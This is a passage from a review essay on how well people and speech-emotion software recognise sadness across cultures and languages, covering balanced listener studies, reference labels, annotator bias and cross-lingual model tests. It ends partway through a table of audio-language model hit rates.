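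The two sides are partly asking different questions. Matsumoto's design tests whether people read the same expression differently on a Japanese face and on a white one, while Elfenbein and Ambady ask how well people read the expressions that other groups actually produce. The second question is closer to judging users from several countries with software, because nobody standardises the users' faces and voices first.

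### Sad voices

Early balanced studies of the voice had conflicting results. In the Canadian experiment by Albas and colleagues, white and Cree men expressed happiness, sadness, anger and love, and the researchers filtered the recordings to make the words unintelligible. Each group of listeners did better with its own speakers. McCluskey and Albas (1981) used similar filtering with Canadians and Mexicans, but the Mexican listeners did better with both sets of speakers, and both groups did better with the Mexican speakers.

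In *Cross-cultural emotional prosody recognition* (Paulmann and Uskul, 2014), two actresses recorded nonsense sentences, one in English and the other in Chinese, in seven tones: angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad and pleasantly surprised. In a pilot study, listeners from each actress's own country recognised sadness in 81% of the selected English sentences and 80% of the Chinese ones, so the two actresses expressed sadness about equally clearly. The main study tested 106 white British students and 110 East Asian students, most of them Cantonese speakers. Each group recognised emotions better in its own language, and the two groups made similar errors.

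Paulmann and Uskul call their design "quasi-balanced" because the East Asian students spoke English while the British students spoke no Chinese. A more serious limitation is that each language had only one speaker, so any difference between the English and Chinese recordings could be a difference between the two women who recorded them.

Three later experiments allow a calculation for sadness alone. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, tested 24 Canadians and 23 Chinese people who had left China no more than two years earlier. Both groups heard nonsense sentences in English, Mandarin and Hindi, from four speakers per language, and chose among anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or shout?*, compared 25 Chinese and 25 Arab listeners in Montréal, who heard two speakers each of Mandarin, Arabic and English.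 All the listeners spoke English well, but neither group knew the other's language.

These two studies report unbiased hit rates, which are the hit rate multiplied by the share of "sad" answers that were right. This lowers the score of listeners who answer "sad" too readily. The same calculation for the nine-country study gives .80 × .73 = .58 for the German students and .58 × .45 = .26 for those in Jakarta.

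The third experiment has the most carefully controlled material. Liang (2025), in *When speech becomes emotional*, had eight Dutch and eight Korean actors speak the same nonsense sentence, made of sounds that fit both languages, in eight emotions. Before each recording the actors relived an episode from their own lives. The listeners, 31 Dutch and 24 Korean students who did not know each other's language, chose among nine answers.

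The table gives the scores for sadness. Zhang and Pell's scores are averages across strong and weak expressions. The unbiased hit rates are multiplied by 100 and are not directly comparable with Liang's ordinary hit rates.

| Study | Language of the speakers | Listeners from the speakers' group | Listeners from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Pell, unbiased | English | 79 (Canadian) | 75 (Chinese) |
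| Zhang and Pell, unbiased | Mandarin | 82 (Chinese) | 64 (Canadian) |
| Pell and colleagues, unbiased | Mandarin | 69 (Chinese) | 63 (Arab) |
| Pell and colleagues, unbiased | Arabic | 44 (Arab) | 40 (Chinese) |
| Liang, ordinary | Dutch | 81 (Dutch) | 83 (Korean) |
| Liang, ordinary | Korean | 81 (Korean) | 73 (Dutch) |

Home listeners did better in five of the six rows, usually by single digits. In the sixth, Korean students who had never learned any Dutch recognised sadness in Dutch voices slightly more often than Dutch students did. The Korean students may have answered "sad" more readily, which would raise an ordinary hit rate, but these figures are hard to read as evidence that East Asian listeners are poor at hearing sadness.

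Across all eight emotions, Liang found an in-group advantage of 9 points for the Dutch and 7 for the Koreans. Among the negative emotions, the Korean listeners had an advantage only for the quiet ones, sadness and irritation, where it averaged 16 points. They did 1 point worse with sad Korean voices than with sad Dutch ones, so irritation must have contributed an advantage of more than 30 points. The printed scores for irritation cannot confirm this, because the Korean listeners' row is an exact copy of their row for anger, presumably by mistake.

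In the experiment by Pell and colleagues, which language the speakers used mattered much more than whether listeners shared it. Both groups recognised sadness far better, and sooner, in Mandarin than in Arabic. The researchers played excerpts of 200, 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds before the complete sentence, and measured how much a listener needed to hear before settling on the right answer. On average, both groups needed a little under half a second for sad Mandarin and about nine tenths of a second for sad Arabic. The Arab listeners thus needed longer to recognise sadness in their native language than in one they did not know.

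These results don't show that Mandarin speakers express sadness more clearly. In Zhang and Pell's experiment, the Canadians did 15 points worse with sad Mandarin than with sad English. Chinese listeners living in Montréal scored 75 with one experiment's recordings of sad English and 39 with the other's, although both sets came from Marc Pell's laboratory at McGill University. That 36-point gap is larger than any cultural gap in the table. Zhang and Pell had picked the best-recognised recordings from four speakers, whereas the newer study used two speakers, tried to keep the languages similar in difficulty, and had longer, more repetitive sessions.

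All of these researchers kept only recordings that listeners from the speakers' own group had recognised well. This is sensible quality control, but it probably inflates the in-group advantage, because it keeps any recordings with cues that only home listeners understand and discards any that only foreigners would have understood. It would be fairer to have both groups screen the recordings, or to use them unscreened.

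### Sad faces

Matsumoto's own evidence comes from a set of photographs he built with Paul Ekman to satisfy the demand for equivalence. They took roughly 5,000 pictures of about 75 people, coded the muscle movements in the promising ones, and kept 56, eight for each of seven emotions. Half show white people and half show Japanese people. All eight sad faces show the same muscles contracted to the same degree.

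Yu-Qi Cong and her colleagues took the opposite approach and let expressions vary. Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, showed short videos of Dutch and Chinese people to 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese viewers. Half the expressions were posed and half spontaneous. The viewers chose among eight emotions, including compassion, which people easily confuse with sadness. These are the hit rates for sadness in both sets of material:

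| Material | Faces | Viewers from the same group | Viewers from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto, standardised photographs | White | 91 (American) | 78 (Japanese) |
| Matsumoto, standardised photographs | Japanese | 74 (Japanese) | 95 (American) |
| Cong and colleagues, posed video | Dutch | 40 (Dutch) | 39 (Chinese) |
| Cong and colleagues, posed video | Chinese | 41 (Chinese) | 40 (Dutch) |
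| Cong and colleagues, spontaneous video | Dutch | 21 (Dutch) | 26 (Chinese) |
| Cong and colleagues, spontaneous video | Chinese | 23 (Chinese) | 22 (Dutch) |

The Americans recognised the photographed sadness more often than the Japanese did, whichever face displayed it. Their lead was larger for the Japanese faces, the reverse of an in-group advantage. Matsumoto treats this as a difference between perceivers, and the design supports him because the expressions were the same. The results don't show whether the Japanese viewers saw less sadness or found the available labels a poorer fit. They also don't rule out dialects of expression, because the selection method had removed any that existed.

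The videos by Cong and colleagues could have revealed dialects, but they show almost none for sadness. The four hit rates for posed sadness lie between 39% and 41%. Each is based on about 1,500 judgments, so chance alone would shift it by about a percentage point. In the spontaneous videos, Chinese viewers recognised Dutch sadness slightly better than Dutch viewers did.

The results for all eight emotions were less uniform. Dutch viewers did better than Chinese viewers (a perceiver effect), and both groups did better with Chinese faces (an expresser effect, due in large part to fear). There was no mutual in-group advantage, because Dutch viewers did better than Chinese viewers even on posed Chinese faces (36% against 34%). The match effect for posed expressions was still about 2 points and statistically significant. Whether this counts as an in-group advantage depends on which of the two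 definitions one uses.

Chinese viewers were no worse than Dutch viewers at recognising sadness in posed Dutch expressions, but they were somewhat more likely to see sadness in expressions of other emotions. They judged 14% of those other Dutch expressions to be sad, against 9% for the Dutch viewers. They mistook 21% of the angry Dutch faces for sad ones, against 12% for the Dutch viewers, and both groups often mistook compassion for sadness. With posed Chinese faces, the two groups wrongly saw sadness at nearly equal rates, 11% and 10%.

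Recognition was poor throughout. Even viewers judging people from their own country recognised only about 40% of the posed sad faces and just over 20% of the spontaneous ones. This is partly because viewers chose from a long list of answers that included compassion. The rates are still far below the 91% for standardised photographs, and the drop from photographs to spontaneous video is much larger than every difference between cultures in the table except the one between American and Japanese viewers.

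### Groups within one country

Elfenbein and Ambady found that the in-group advantage was smaller when the ethnic groups lived in the same country. This is often true of a system's users. They also found that members of majority groups judged the emotions of minority groups less accurately than the reverse. Minorities probably get more practice, but the pooled data cannot prove that this is the reason.

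The evidence about African Americans and European Americans in this exchange is limited. In a study published in 1993, Matsumoto showed the standardised photographs to 36 European American, 46 Asian American, 21 African American and 21 Hispanic viewers, and emphasises that the European and Asian Americans did not differ. The photographs contained no African American faces, so the study did not test whether European Americans misread sadness in African Americans, which would be the human counterpart of a system trained mostly on white faces. It also tested no voices.

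The Canadian experiment with Cree and white men used voices from two groups in one country and found one of the largest in-group advantages in the early literature. The researchers warned that the uncontrolled wording made the result hard to interpret. Filtering hides words but leaves the rhythm and length of sentences, so each group may have recognised familiar phrasing as well as familiar expressions of emotion.

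### Which cause the evidence favours

The table below shows the effects for sadness, in points, calculated with the three formulas from the balanced studies. The group named in a cell had the higher score.

| Study | Perceiver effect | Expresser effect | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice: Zhang and Pell, English and Mandarin | Chinese +7 | English +4 | +11 |
| Voice: Pell and colleagues, Mandarin and Arabic | Chinese +1 | Mandarin +24 | +5 |
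| Voice: Liang, Dutch and Korean | Korean +5 | Dutch +4 | +3 |
| Face: Matsumoto, photographs | American +17 | under 1 | −4 |
| Face: Cong and colleagues, posed | 0 | Chinese +1 | +1 |
| Face: Cong and colleagues, spontaneous | Chinese +3 | Dutch +1 | −2 |

For the voice, the evidence suggests that listeners recognise sadness modestly better when the speaker shares their culture. This match effect is positive in all three studies, but none of them reported a test of it for sadness alone, and the smallest effect could easily be due to chance. In each study, the effect for sadness is about half the effect for all emotions, which is 20, 11 and 8 points respectively. Matsumoto's idea about clarity offers one explanation, since clear expressions leave less room for cultural knowledge to help, and sadness was the best-recognised emotion in two of the three studies.

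The expresser effects in the voice vary too much to support any general claim about which cultures sound sadder. The largest, 24 points, compares two Mandarin speakers with two Arabic speakers. The Mandarin result reversed between the two Montréal experiments, which suggests that this difference reflects those particular speakers and recordings.

These studies provide little support for the idea that non-Western listeners are worse at hearing sadness. Chinese listeners did at least as well as Canadian ones, although knowing English helped them, and Korean listeners did at least as well as Dutch ones without such help. Poor perception is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 58% in Jakarta. A cultural mismatch between speaker and listener is more likely, but it probably does not explain the whole gap. The Indonesian students trailed the German ones by 22 points, whereas home listeners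 in the table of sad voices led by 6 points on average and never by more than 18. The particular clips or unfamiliarity with the task may account for the rest. None of these studies included Indonesian listeners or speakers, so this is an inference from other countries.

A mismatch between the cultures of expresser and perceiver has almost no effect on the recognition of sad faces. The effect is within 4 points of zero in all three sets of material and negative in two. The effects of the expresser's culture are just as small. The perceiver's culture has a large effect between Americans and Japanese looking at standardised photographs, but none between Dutch and Chinese people watching posed videos. Differences between countries in recognising sad faces therefore seem to come mainly from the viewers, including how they understand and use the labels, and they depend on which countries are compared.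 This kind of gap cannot arise when a single system judges everyone, but it can arise earlier, when people from one country decide which training faces are sad.

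## What counts as the correct answer

To score a listener, a viewer or a program, researchers first need a reference label, which is a decision about whether a recording counts as sad. In Scherer's experiments, and in nearly all the balanced studies, the label was the emotion an actor set out to express. Researchers can also ask the people in the recordings what they felt, or ask annotators what they perceived. These methods can produce different labels. A woman who takes a call an hour after a funeral and keeps her voice bright would report being sad, but most annotators would not call her sad. Annotators may also label a man sad because he speaks slowly and flatly, when he is only tired.

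### Three kinds of label

An actor's intention is the easiest label to know, because the researcher assigned it. It shows whether people can convey sadness on purpose and whether others recognise it. But the actors may not be sad, and the wording of the request affects the expressions they make. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* explains that earlier studies typically gave amateurs a prompt with little detail, such as the death of a cousin, and asked what expression they would make. This encourages stereotypes, such as a frown.

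The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues analysed photographs of professional actors portraying 13 kinds of emotion in detailed scenarios. According to the abstract, which MindBlog (2021) reprinted, the actors' faces varied a great deal. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with facial movements that were even moderately consistent and distinctive, so sadness did not.

Researchers disagree about how posed expressions affect comparisons between cultures. Barrett's group argues that posed expressions are caricatures, which makes people in different countries agree more than they would about real ones. For the voice, *Vocal communication across cultures* raises the possibility that deliberate expressions are instead harder to identify across distant cultures, because they depend more on the speech habits of a particular language. For sad faces, at least, Cong and colleagues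 found almost no difference between Dutch and Chinese viewers, whether the expressions were posed or real.

A person's own report is the only label that directly concerns how she feels. But she may not want to admit sadness to a stranger or an employer, and the nearest translation of the word she uses may cover a slightly different range of feelings. She may also show no sign of her sadness. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, describes learned rules about when to show or hide emotions. It says that Asian cultures encourage people to mask negative emotions and exaggerate positive ones, which is a very broad generalisation. If a sad person smiles politely, a viewer who sees no sadness has not misread the face, but software sold as a sadness detector has still failed if it doesn't detect any.

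Agreement among annotators shows how a recording strikes people like them. That is a reasonable standard for a program meant to respond as an attentive listener would. It is weaker evidence of what the recorded person felt, partly because annotators often judge short clips without knowing what happened before. People judged the emotion in the actors' photographs differently when Barrett's group also showed them the scenarios.

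### Sad voices in Namibia

The clearest example of how much the answer depends on the question is a dispute about the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia who have little contact with Western culture. Two research groups played them similar sounds and reached opposite conclusions.

Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2009), in *Universal vocal signals of emotion*, tested 29 Himba and 25 British adults with wordless sounds, such as screams and laughs, that English speakers had recorded. Each listener first heard a short story in their own language. In the sadness story, someone learns that a family member has died and feels very sad (Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reprints the story from the study's 2010 journal version). The experimenter asked how the person felt, to check that the listener had understood, and then played two sounds by clicking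 two computer mice in turn. The listener pointed to the mouse that had made the sound the person in the story would make. For sadness, the correct answer was sobbing.

The sadness scores follow from the test statistics, which are 9.96 for the Himba and 81.00 for the British. When guessing gives 50%, the statistic is

chi-square = (2k − n)² / n

where n is the number of trials and k the number of correct answers. Every listener had four sadness trials, so n is 116 for the Himba and 100 for the British. That gives 75 correct answers for the Himba (65%) and 95 for the British (95%). The Himba result is well above chance, but 65% with two options is a modest score. It converts to a pi of .65, against .85 for the students in Jakarta.

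Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) removed the stories in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*. They played similar sounds, recorded by Americans, to 24 Himba adults and 24 visitors to the Boston Museum of Science, and asked them to name the emotion in their own words. The translator had also worked for Sauter. If a listener described an action or an event, the researchers asked for a single word for the feeling. Two coders then compared each answer with the intended emotion, without knowing which group the answer came from.

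The figures for sadness are in Gendron (2013), in *Relativity in the Perception of Emotion Across Cultures*, Maria Gendron's doctoral thesis, which covers the same data. Each group gave 48 answers to the sound of crying. The coders scored them in several ways:

| What counts as correct | American listeners (%) | Himba listeners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Sad" or a close synonym | 58 | 2 |
| Any unpleasant feeling | 83 | 58 |
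| A fitting action or situation, such as "crying" | 4 | 58 |

The 2% is one answer out of 48, so by the first standard the Himba do not recognise sadness in the voice. But they gave a fitting action or situation 28 times out of 48, exactly as often as the Americans gave a word for sadness. If either kind of answer counts, the Himba were right 28 or 29 times and the Americans between 28 and 30 times, and the cultural difference disappears.

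Gendron and colleagues would not accept the combined standard. They think perceiving an emotion means inferring a state of mind, and somebody who says "crying" has only identified a behaviour. They also have an answer to the objection that the Himba simply prefer to talk about actions. According to the thesis, the Himba mentioned a state of mind in about half of their answers to the crying sounds, roughly 25 times and often after prompting, but only one of those answers was a word for sadness. The Himba also applied the word for "fear" to many different sounds, so their words for feelings evidently did not match the nine categories the American speakers had in mind.

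Vocabulary is also the weak point of free labelling. *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, a study of listeners in Portugal and Guinea-Bissau, notes that the method depends on language, and that Gendron's Himba and American groups differed in schooling and wealth as well as culture. Seventeen of the 24 Americans had at least a bachelor's degree, and none of the three Himba villages had an established school. Even the Americans missed sadness in 42% of their answers, although other Americans had agreed far more often about the same recordings when they chose from a list.

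The story task has a different weakness, because a listener can succeed without recognising sadness. In half of Sauter's trials, the wrong sound was pleasant, such as laughter. A listener who could tell only pleasant from unpleasant sounds would get all of those right and guess on the rest, scoring 75%. The Himba scored 65%, so this could explain their overall score for sadness.

Gendron and colleagues therefore repeated the story task with 37 other Himba listeners, choosing wrong sounds that matched the right one in pleasantness, in how agitated they sounded, in both or in neither. The listeners beat chance only when the two sounds were equally agitated but differed in pleasantness, and then only slightly (61%). They did no better than guessing when the sounds matched in both respects, as a growl of anger and an "eww" of disgust do.

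This second experiment is less decisive than the first. Each listener had only four or five trials of each type, and scores varied so much between people that a group had to score about 60% to differ reliably from the 50% expected by chance. The experiment could easily have missed a modest real ability. The listeners also fell back to chance when the sounds differed in both respects, which should have been the easiest condition, and the researchers could only speculate about why. There were too few trials to report results for sadness separately.

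Sauter's side replied with *Emotional vocalizations are recognized across cultures regardless of the valence of distractors* (2015), whose title is its conclusion ("valence" means pleasantness). Two studies of other populations support the same conclusion. In one, *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations* (Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2013), Swedish listeners judged sounds made by actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. For negative sounds, the listeners chose only among negative emotions, so they could not rely on pleasantness, but they still recognised sadness more often than chance.

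In 2016, Daniel Cordaro, Dacher Keltner and colleagues ran a story task with 17 emotions (Penn State reprints their results). Listeners in ten countries matched the right sound to the sad story between 85% and 100% of the time. Germany and the United States had the lowest scores, and China had 94% and Japan 93%. In a remote village in Bhutan, sadness was the best recognised of the 17 emotions. These results make it hard to believe that the link between sobbing and loss is a Western convention. They do not show that people everywhere would spontaneously describe a sobbing stranger as sad, because the story had already suggested sadness to the listeners.

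Giving people emotion words can also change how they sort faces. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues gave Himba and American adults 36 photographs of six people each posing six expressions, and asked them to make piles of people who felt the same. Without emotion words, the Americans mixed the sad faces with the disgusted ones. Only Americans who heard a list of six words, including "sadness", before and at intervals during the sorting made a separate sad pile. The Himba did not make a distinct sad pile with or without the words. Forced choice gives everyone such a list, so some of the agreement in Scherer's tables probably comes from the list itself.

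### How often sad people look sad

All of these experiments start from an expression and ask how people interpret it. A system that claims to find sad people also depends on whether sad people produce the expression. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined this for the face in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which reviews more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. They concluded that people frown when sad more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary substantially between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation. Similar facial movements also accompany different emotions. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

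When few sad people frown, even a system that detects frowns perfectly can be poor at recognising sadness. In an invented example, 100 people in a group of 1,000 are sad. Of these, 30 frown, as do 45 (5%) of the other 900. The system would find 30 of the 100 sad people, and 45 of the 75 people it identified as sad (60%) would not be.

Basic emotion theorists, who hold that many emotions have evolved expressions that people share across cultures, reply that this criticism addresses too simple a version of their theory. Keltner and Alan Cowen, two of the most active, argue that researchers have concentrated on six emotions and one stock pose for each, when people feel and show many more. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 study built on their approach, analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 emotionally evocative videos. Most of the viewers were in North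 America, Europe and Japan, and they reported their feelings in English or Japanese. The reports differed along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them.

This is better evidence than actors' portrayals, because the reference label is what people said they felt. But it contradicts Barrett's review less than it may seem to. A movement can be a statistically reliable sign of a feeling over tens of thousands of reactions and still be weak evidence of what one person feels on one occasion, and the researchers report "massive individual differences in experience". They also found that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries while representing similar experiences. If sadness produces a fainter movement in one country, a system trained to expect the stronger movement seen in another will miss it.

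### The people who label training data

Developers rarely know what the people in their recordings felt, so many rely on annotators, who often disagree. For CREMA-D, a public collection of 7,442 clips from 91 actors, Houwei Cao and colleagues asked more than 2,000 online raters in 2014 to identify the emotion. The raters' answers matched the actor's intention for 41% of the clips with sound only, 58% with silent video and 64% with both. Sadness had the lowest match rate of the six categories. A developer who uses this collection has to choose between the actors' labels and the raters', and the choice matters most for sadness.

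Raters also disagree with each other. AffectNet, a 2017 collection by Ali Mollahosseini and colleagues, contains photographs found through web searches in six languages. Annotators at the University of Denver labelled about 450,000 of them, nearly always with one person per picture. When two people labelled the same 36,000 pictures, they agreed on 61%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from faces that do not clearly show any one emotion, and these two causes cannot be told apart when a picture has only one label.

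A face may also look sad to annotators from one country and not to those from another. In 2012, Rachael Jack and colleagues tried to measure directly what people expect an emotion to look like. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* explains the method. A computer program picks a few of 42 possible facial movements at random, gives each a random speed and strength, and combines them into an animation lasting 1.25 seconds. The viewer says which of six emotions it resembles. After many animations, the researchers can work out which movements lead that viewer to answer "sad", without deciding in advance what a sad face looks like.

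They did this with 15 European and 15 Chinese viewers. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, each emotion had its own set of movements for the Europeans, while the Chinese viewers' sets were less consistent and partly overlapped. The Europeans relied more on the mouth and the Chinese more on the eyes. An annotator who looks for lowered lip corners and one who looks at the eyes could therefore label the same photograph differently, even if each applied their own standard correctly. The samples were small, though, and the method measures expectations, not how people respond to real faces. Disa Sauter and Frank Eisner criticised the conclusions, but Jack, Garrod and colleagues (2013) maintained in *Reply to Sauter and Eisner* that "differences outweigh commonalities".

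Sadness may be less affected than other emotions. The 2026 paper *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* lists fear, surprise, anger and disgust, but not sadness, as emotions that East Asian viewers often recognise less well than Western viewers do. Cong and colleagues' videos suggest that the more likely problem is faces wrongly labelled sad. If their Dutch and Chinese viewers had been annotating the posed Dutch faces, the two groups would have given about the same number of correct sad labels, but the Chinese group would have given more incorrect ones.

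A set of labels can suit one group of perceivers better than another. Gendron and colleagues collected online ratings of their photographs from 560 people, all in North America. Some rated how sad or angry each face looked, and others rated how much it was frowning or smiling. The emotion ratings helped explain how Americans had sorted the photographs, beyond what the behaviour ratings explained. For the Himba who sorted without emotion words, the behaviour ratings were enough to explain the sorting. A program trained on the North American emotion ratings would imitate an American viewer fairly well and a Himba viewer poorly.

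Suppose that annotators from country A label recordings of 1,000 people from A and 1,000 from country B. In each group 200 people feel sad. The annotators label 180 of the sad people from A as sad but only 120 of those from B, and in each group they also wrongly label 40 others as sad. A program trained on these labels reproduces 90% of the sad labels in each group and, for simplicity, labels nobody else as sad. The figures are invented.

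| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People who feel sad | 200 | 200 |
| Sad people with the label "sad" | 180 | 120 |
| Other people with the label "sad" | 40 | 40 |
| Hit rate measured against the labels | 90% | 90% |
| Share of sad people the program finds | 81% | 54% |

The program misses 46% of the sad people from B and 19% of those from A. Reporting its errors separately for each country would not reveal this gap, because the program does equally well for both when measured against the labels. A better program that found some of the 80 sad people the annotators overlooked in B would score worse, because each would count as a false alarm.

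The gap in a real system would probably be smaller, since the balanced studies found only a modest home advantage for sad voices and almost none for sad faces. But most of those studies used actors and pre-selected clips, so they are weak evidence of how much annotators miss in ordinary conversation. Hiring more annotators from A would not solve the problem, because a majority vote corrects individual mistakes but not shared ones. Annotators from B would probably notice some of the 80 people, and the surest way to learn about the rest is to ask the speakers.

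## Tests of speech systems across languages and speaker groups

Developers usually build a speech emotion system in two stages. First, they train a neural network on many hours of unlabelled speech, typically by having it fill in short hidden stretches, so that it learns a general-purpose representation of speech sounds. Two common choices for this stage are wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. The developers then train the network, or a small component on top of it, to predict the emotion labels on a set of recordings.

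The alternative is an audio-language model, a chatbot-style model that accepts sound as well as text. The tester gives it a clip and a list of emotions and asks it to choose one, so the test is much like Scherer's forced choice. The tester does not train the model to recognise emotion, although its developers may have included emotional recordings in its training data.

### The recordings

*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 corpora (collections of recordings) of emotional speech in 15 languages. In 28 of them, people acted the emotions. The other seven contain speech from podcasts, talk shows, television and online media, which is treated as natural, although one of them (MELD) consists of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. These seven total about 535 hours, compared with 179 hours for the acted corpora, but nearly all of their speech is in English or Mandarin. The exception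 is 400 clips from Urdu talk shows, which last about 18 minutes in total. The 15 languages do not include Indonesian, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese or Korean.

The labels also differ, recording the emotion annotators heard in the natural corpora and the emotion the actor intended in most of the acted ones. The table shows ten corpora, with clip counts from *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026). The last column gives sad clips as a share of all clips labelled anger, fear, happiness, neutral or sadness.

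| Corpus | Language | Recordings | Label | Sad clips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | English | Podcasts | Annotators | 24,629 | 12% |
| BIIC-Podcast | Taiwanese Mandarin | Podcasts | Annotators | 5,679 | 11% |
| ShEMO | Persian | Acted | Annotators | 449 | 16% |
| RESD | Russian | Acted | Intention | 162 | 16% |
| ASED | Amharic | Acted | Annotators | 470 | 19% |
| EmoDB | German | Acted | Intention | 121 | 20% |
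| nEMO | Polish | Acted | Intention | 769 | 20% |
| SUBESCO | Bengali | Acted | Intention | 1,000 | 20% |
| Emozionalmente | Italian | Acted | Intention | 986 | 20% |
| CaFE | French | Acted | Intention | 144 | 22% |

Most acted corpora contain about as much sadness as any other emotion because their designers asked for equal amounts. Sadness is rarer in podcasts, so a "sad" result is less trustworthy there. In the nine-country study, 73% of the German students' "sad" answers were right, but that share would fall to about 60% if sad clips were as rare as in the English podcasts.

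### Training on one language and testing on another

Researchers have known for years that speech systems lose accuracy on a new language. *Cross-lingual and Multilingual Speech Emotion Recognition on English and French* (2018) cites a comparison of eight languages from four families in which recognition across languages was feasible but notably less accurate than recognition within a single language.

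Han, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested both speech models and human listeners on Mandarin and German. They took two versions of wav2vec 2.0, one pretrained on Mandarin and the other on German, and trained each on 1,600 acted clips in its own language, 400 each for anger, happiness, neutral and sadness. The Mandarin clips came from ten speakers and the German ones from a single male actor. They then tested both models on both languages. Six Chinese and six German listeners, none of whom knew the other group's language, judged 12 clips per emotion in each language.

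On larger test sets, the Chinese-trained model's accuracy fell from 94% in Mandarin to 71% in German, and the German-trained model's from 99% in German to 59% in Mandarin. These are the scores with whichever training method worked best, and guessing would give 25%. The table below covers the small set of clips that the listeners also judged. The models' overall scores are averages of the hit rates Han and colleagues report for the four emotions.

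| Clips | Perceiver | All four emotions (%) | Hit rate for sadness (%) | False-sadness rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | Chinese listeners | 80 | 81 | 1 |
| Mandarin | German listeners | 83 | 92 | 6 |
| Mandarin | Chinese-trained model | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| Mandarin | German-trained model | 48 | 37 | 8 |
| German | German listeners | 92 | 96 | 6 |
| German | Chinese listeners | 73 | 83 | 2 |
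| German | German-trained model | 97 | 100 | 2 |
| German | Chinese-trained model | 77 | 100 | 9 |

The German-trained model recognised every sad German clip but only 37% of the sad Mandarin ones. It labelled another 30% neutral, 28% happy and 5% angry. The Chinese-trained model's accuracy for sadness did not drop on German, where it recognised every sad clip. This somewhat overstates its ability to recognise sadness, because it also labelled 22% of the happy German clips as sad.

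When listeners missed sadness, they nearly always labelled the clip neutral. Each group also mistook neutral clips for sad ones at similar rates in both languages, with the German listeners doing so for 17% of the German clips and 18% of the Mandarin ones, and the Chinese listeners for 4% in each. The Germans evidently answer "sad" more readily, which partly explains why they recognised sadness in Mandarin more often than the Chinese did. The German-trained model, by contrast, labelled 7% of the neutral German clips as sad but 23% of the neutral Mandarin ones.

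Pitch may explain the German-trained model's mistakes. Follow-up measurements in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that sad clips had the lowest average pitch in German, while neutral clips had the lowest in Mandarin. A model that learned from German that the lowest voices are sad would call some neutral Mandarin speech sad and miss much of the sad speech, which is roughly what happened. Speaking rate would have been a better guide, since sad clips were the slowest in both languages. But emotion had a statistically significant effect on speaking rate only in the Mandarin recordings, so the German ones provided weaker evidence of this pattern for the model to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation by altering the pitch of the clips.

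The experiment also used only twelve sad clips per language. The German-trained model did about 10 points worse on the listeners' clips than on the larger Mandarin test set, so those clips may have been unusually hard for it. Its German training material came from one male actor, so an apparent difference between German and Mandarin could be a difference between him and other speakers. For the same reason, a near-perfect score on other clips of him doesn't show that the model recognises sadness in Germans generally.

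Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that published models routinely score above 90% on standard corpora and then fail with more diverse speakers, possibly because they recognise the speaker and not just the emotion. They propose testing every model twice with the same training recipe, first on a random split of the recordings, where the same voices appear in training and testing, and then only on voices that are new to the model. The difference between the two results shows how much of the first score depends on familiar speakers. Without the second test, some of what looks like a language gap is just the loss that any new speaker would cause.

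Training on labelled recordings in the new language closes most of the gap. When Han and colleagues trained the German-pretrained model on 1,600 Mandarin clips, it reached 88% in Mandarin, better than the Chinese listeners. The Chinese-pretrained model reached 99% in German after the same kind of training. Both figures again come from familiar speakers in acted recordings. On improvised English conversations, the same procedure brought the German-pretrained model to only 68% and the Chinese-pretrained model to 66%. The German listeners, who spoke English as a second language, reached 74% and the Chinese listeners 64%.

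Sadness can also be hard for a model to recognise in the language it trained on. Geng and colleagues asked listeners to mark the part of each English clip that expressed its emotion most clearly, and compared their markings with the output of a WavLM model trained on emotional English speech. The error rate was the total time missed, mislabelled or wrongly marked, divided by the clip's length. For sadness, the model's error rate was 50%, its worst result, compared with 28% for German listeners and 39% for Chinese listeners. The test used eight clips per emotion.

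Han and colleagues also tested listeners on the Chinese dialect spoken in Tianjin. Chinese listeners scored 68% and German listeners 29%, a far bigger gap than for standard Mandarin. The test didn't measure recognition of sadness, because the dialect recordings contained questions, refusals and expressions of expectation, which the researchers treated as rough equivalents of emotions other than sadness.

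### Audio-language models

Zhao and colleagues tested four open audio-language models in 12 languages, with one corpus per language and up to 150 clips per emotion. The models chose among anger, fear, happiness, neutral and sadness. For each clip the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which emotion, because models can favour a particular position in a list. These are the hit rates for sadness, in per cent:

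| Language | Kimi-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34 | 40 | 29 | 3 |
| Mandarin | 30 | 32 | 15 | 2 |
| Polish | 31 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Russian | 46 | 37 | 23 | 9 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 59 | 37 | 13 | 0 |
| Italian | 62 | 45 | 27 | 5 |
| Amharic | 71 | 47 | 43 | 23 |
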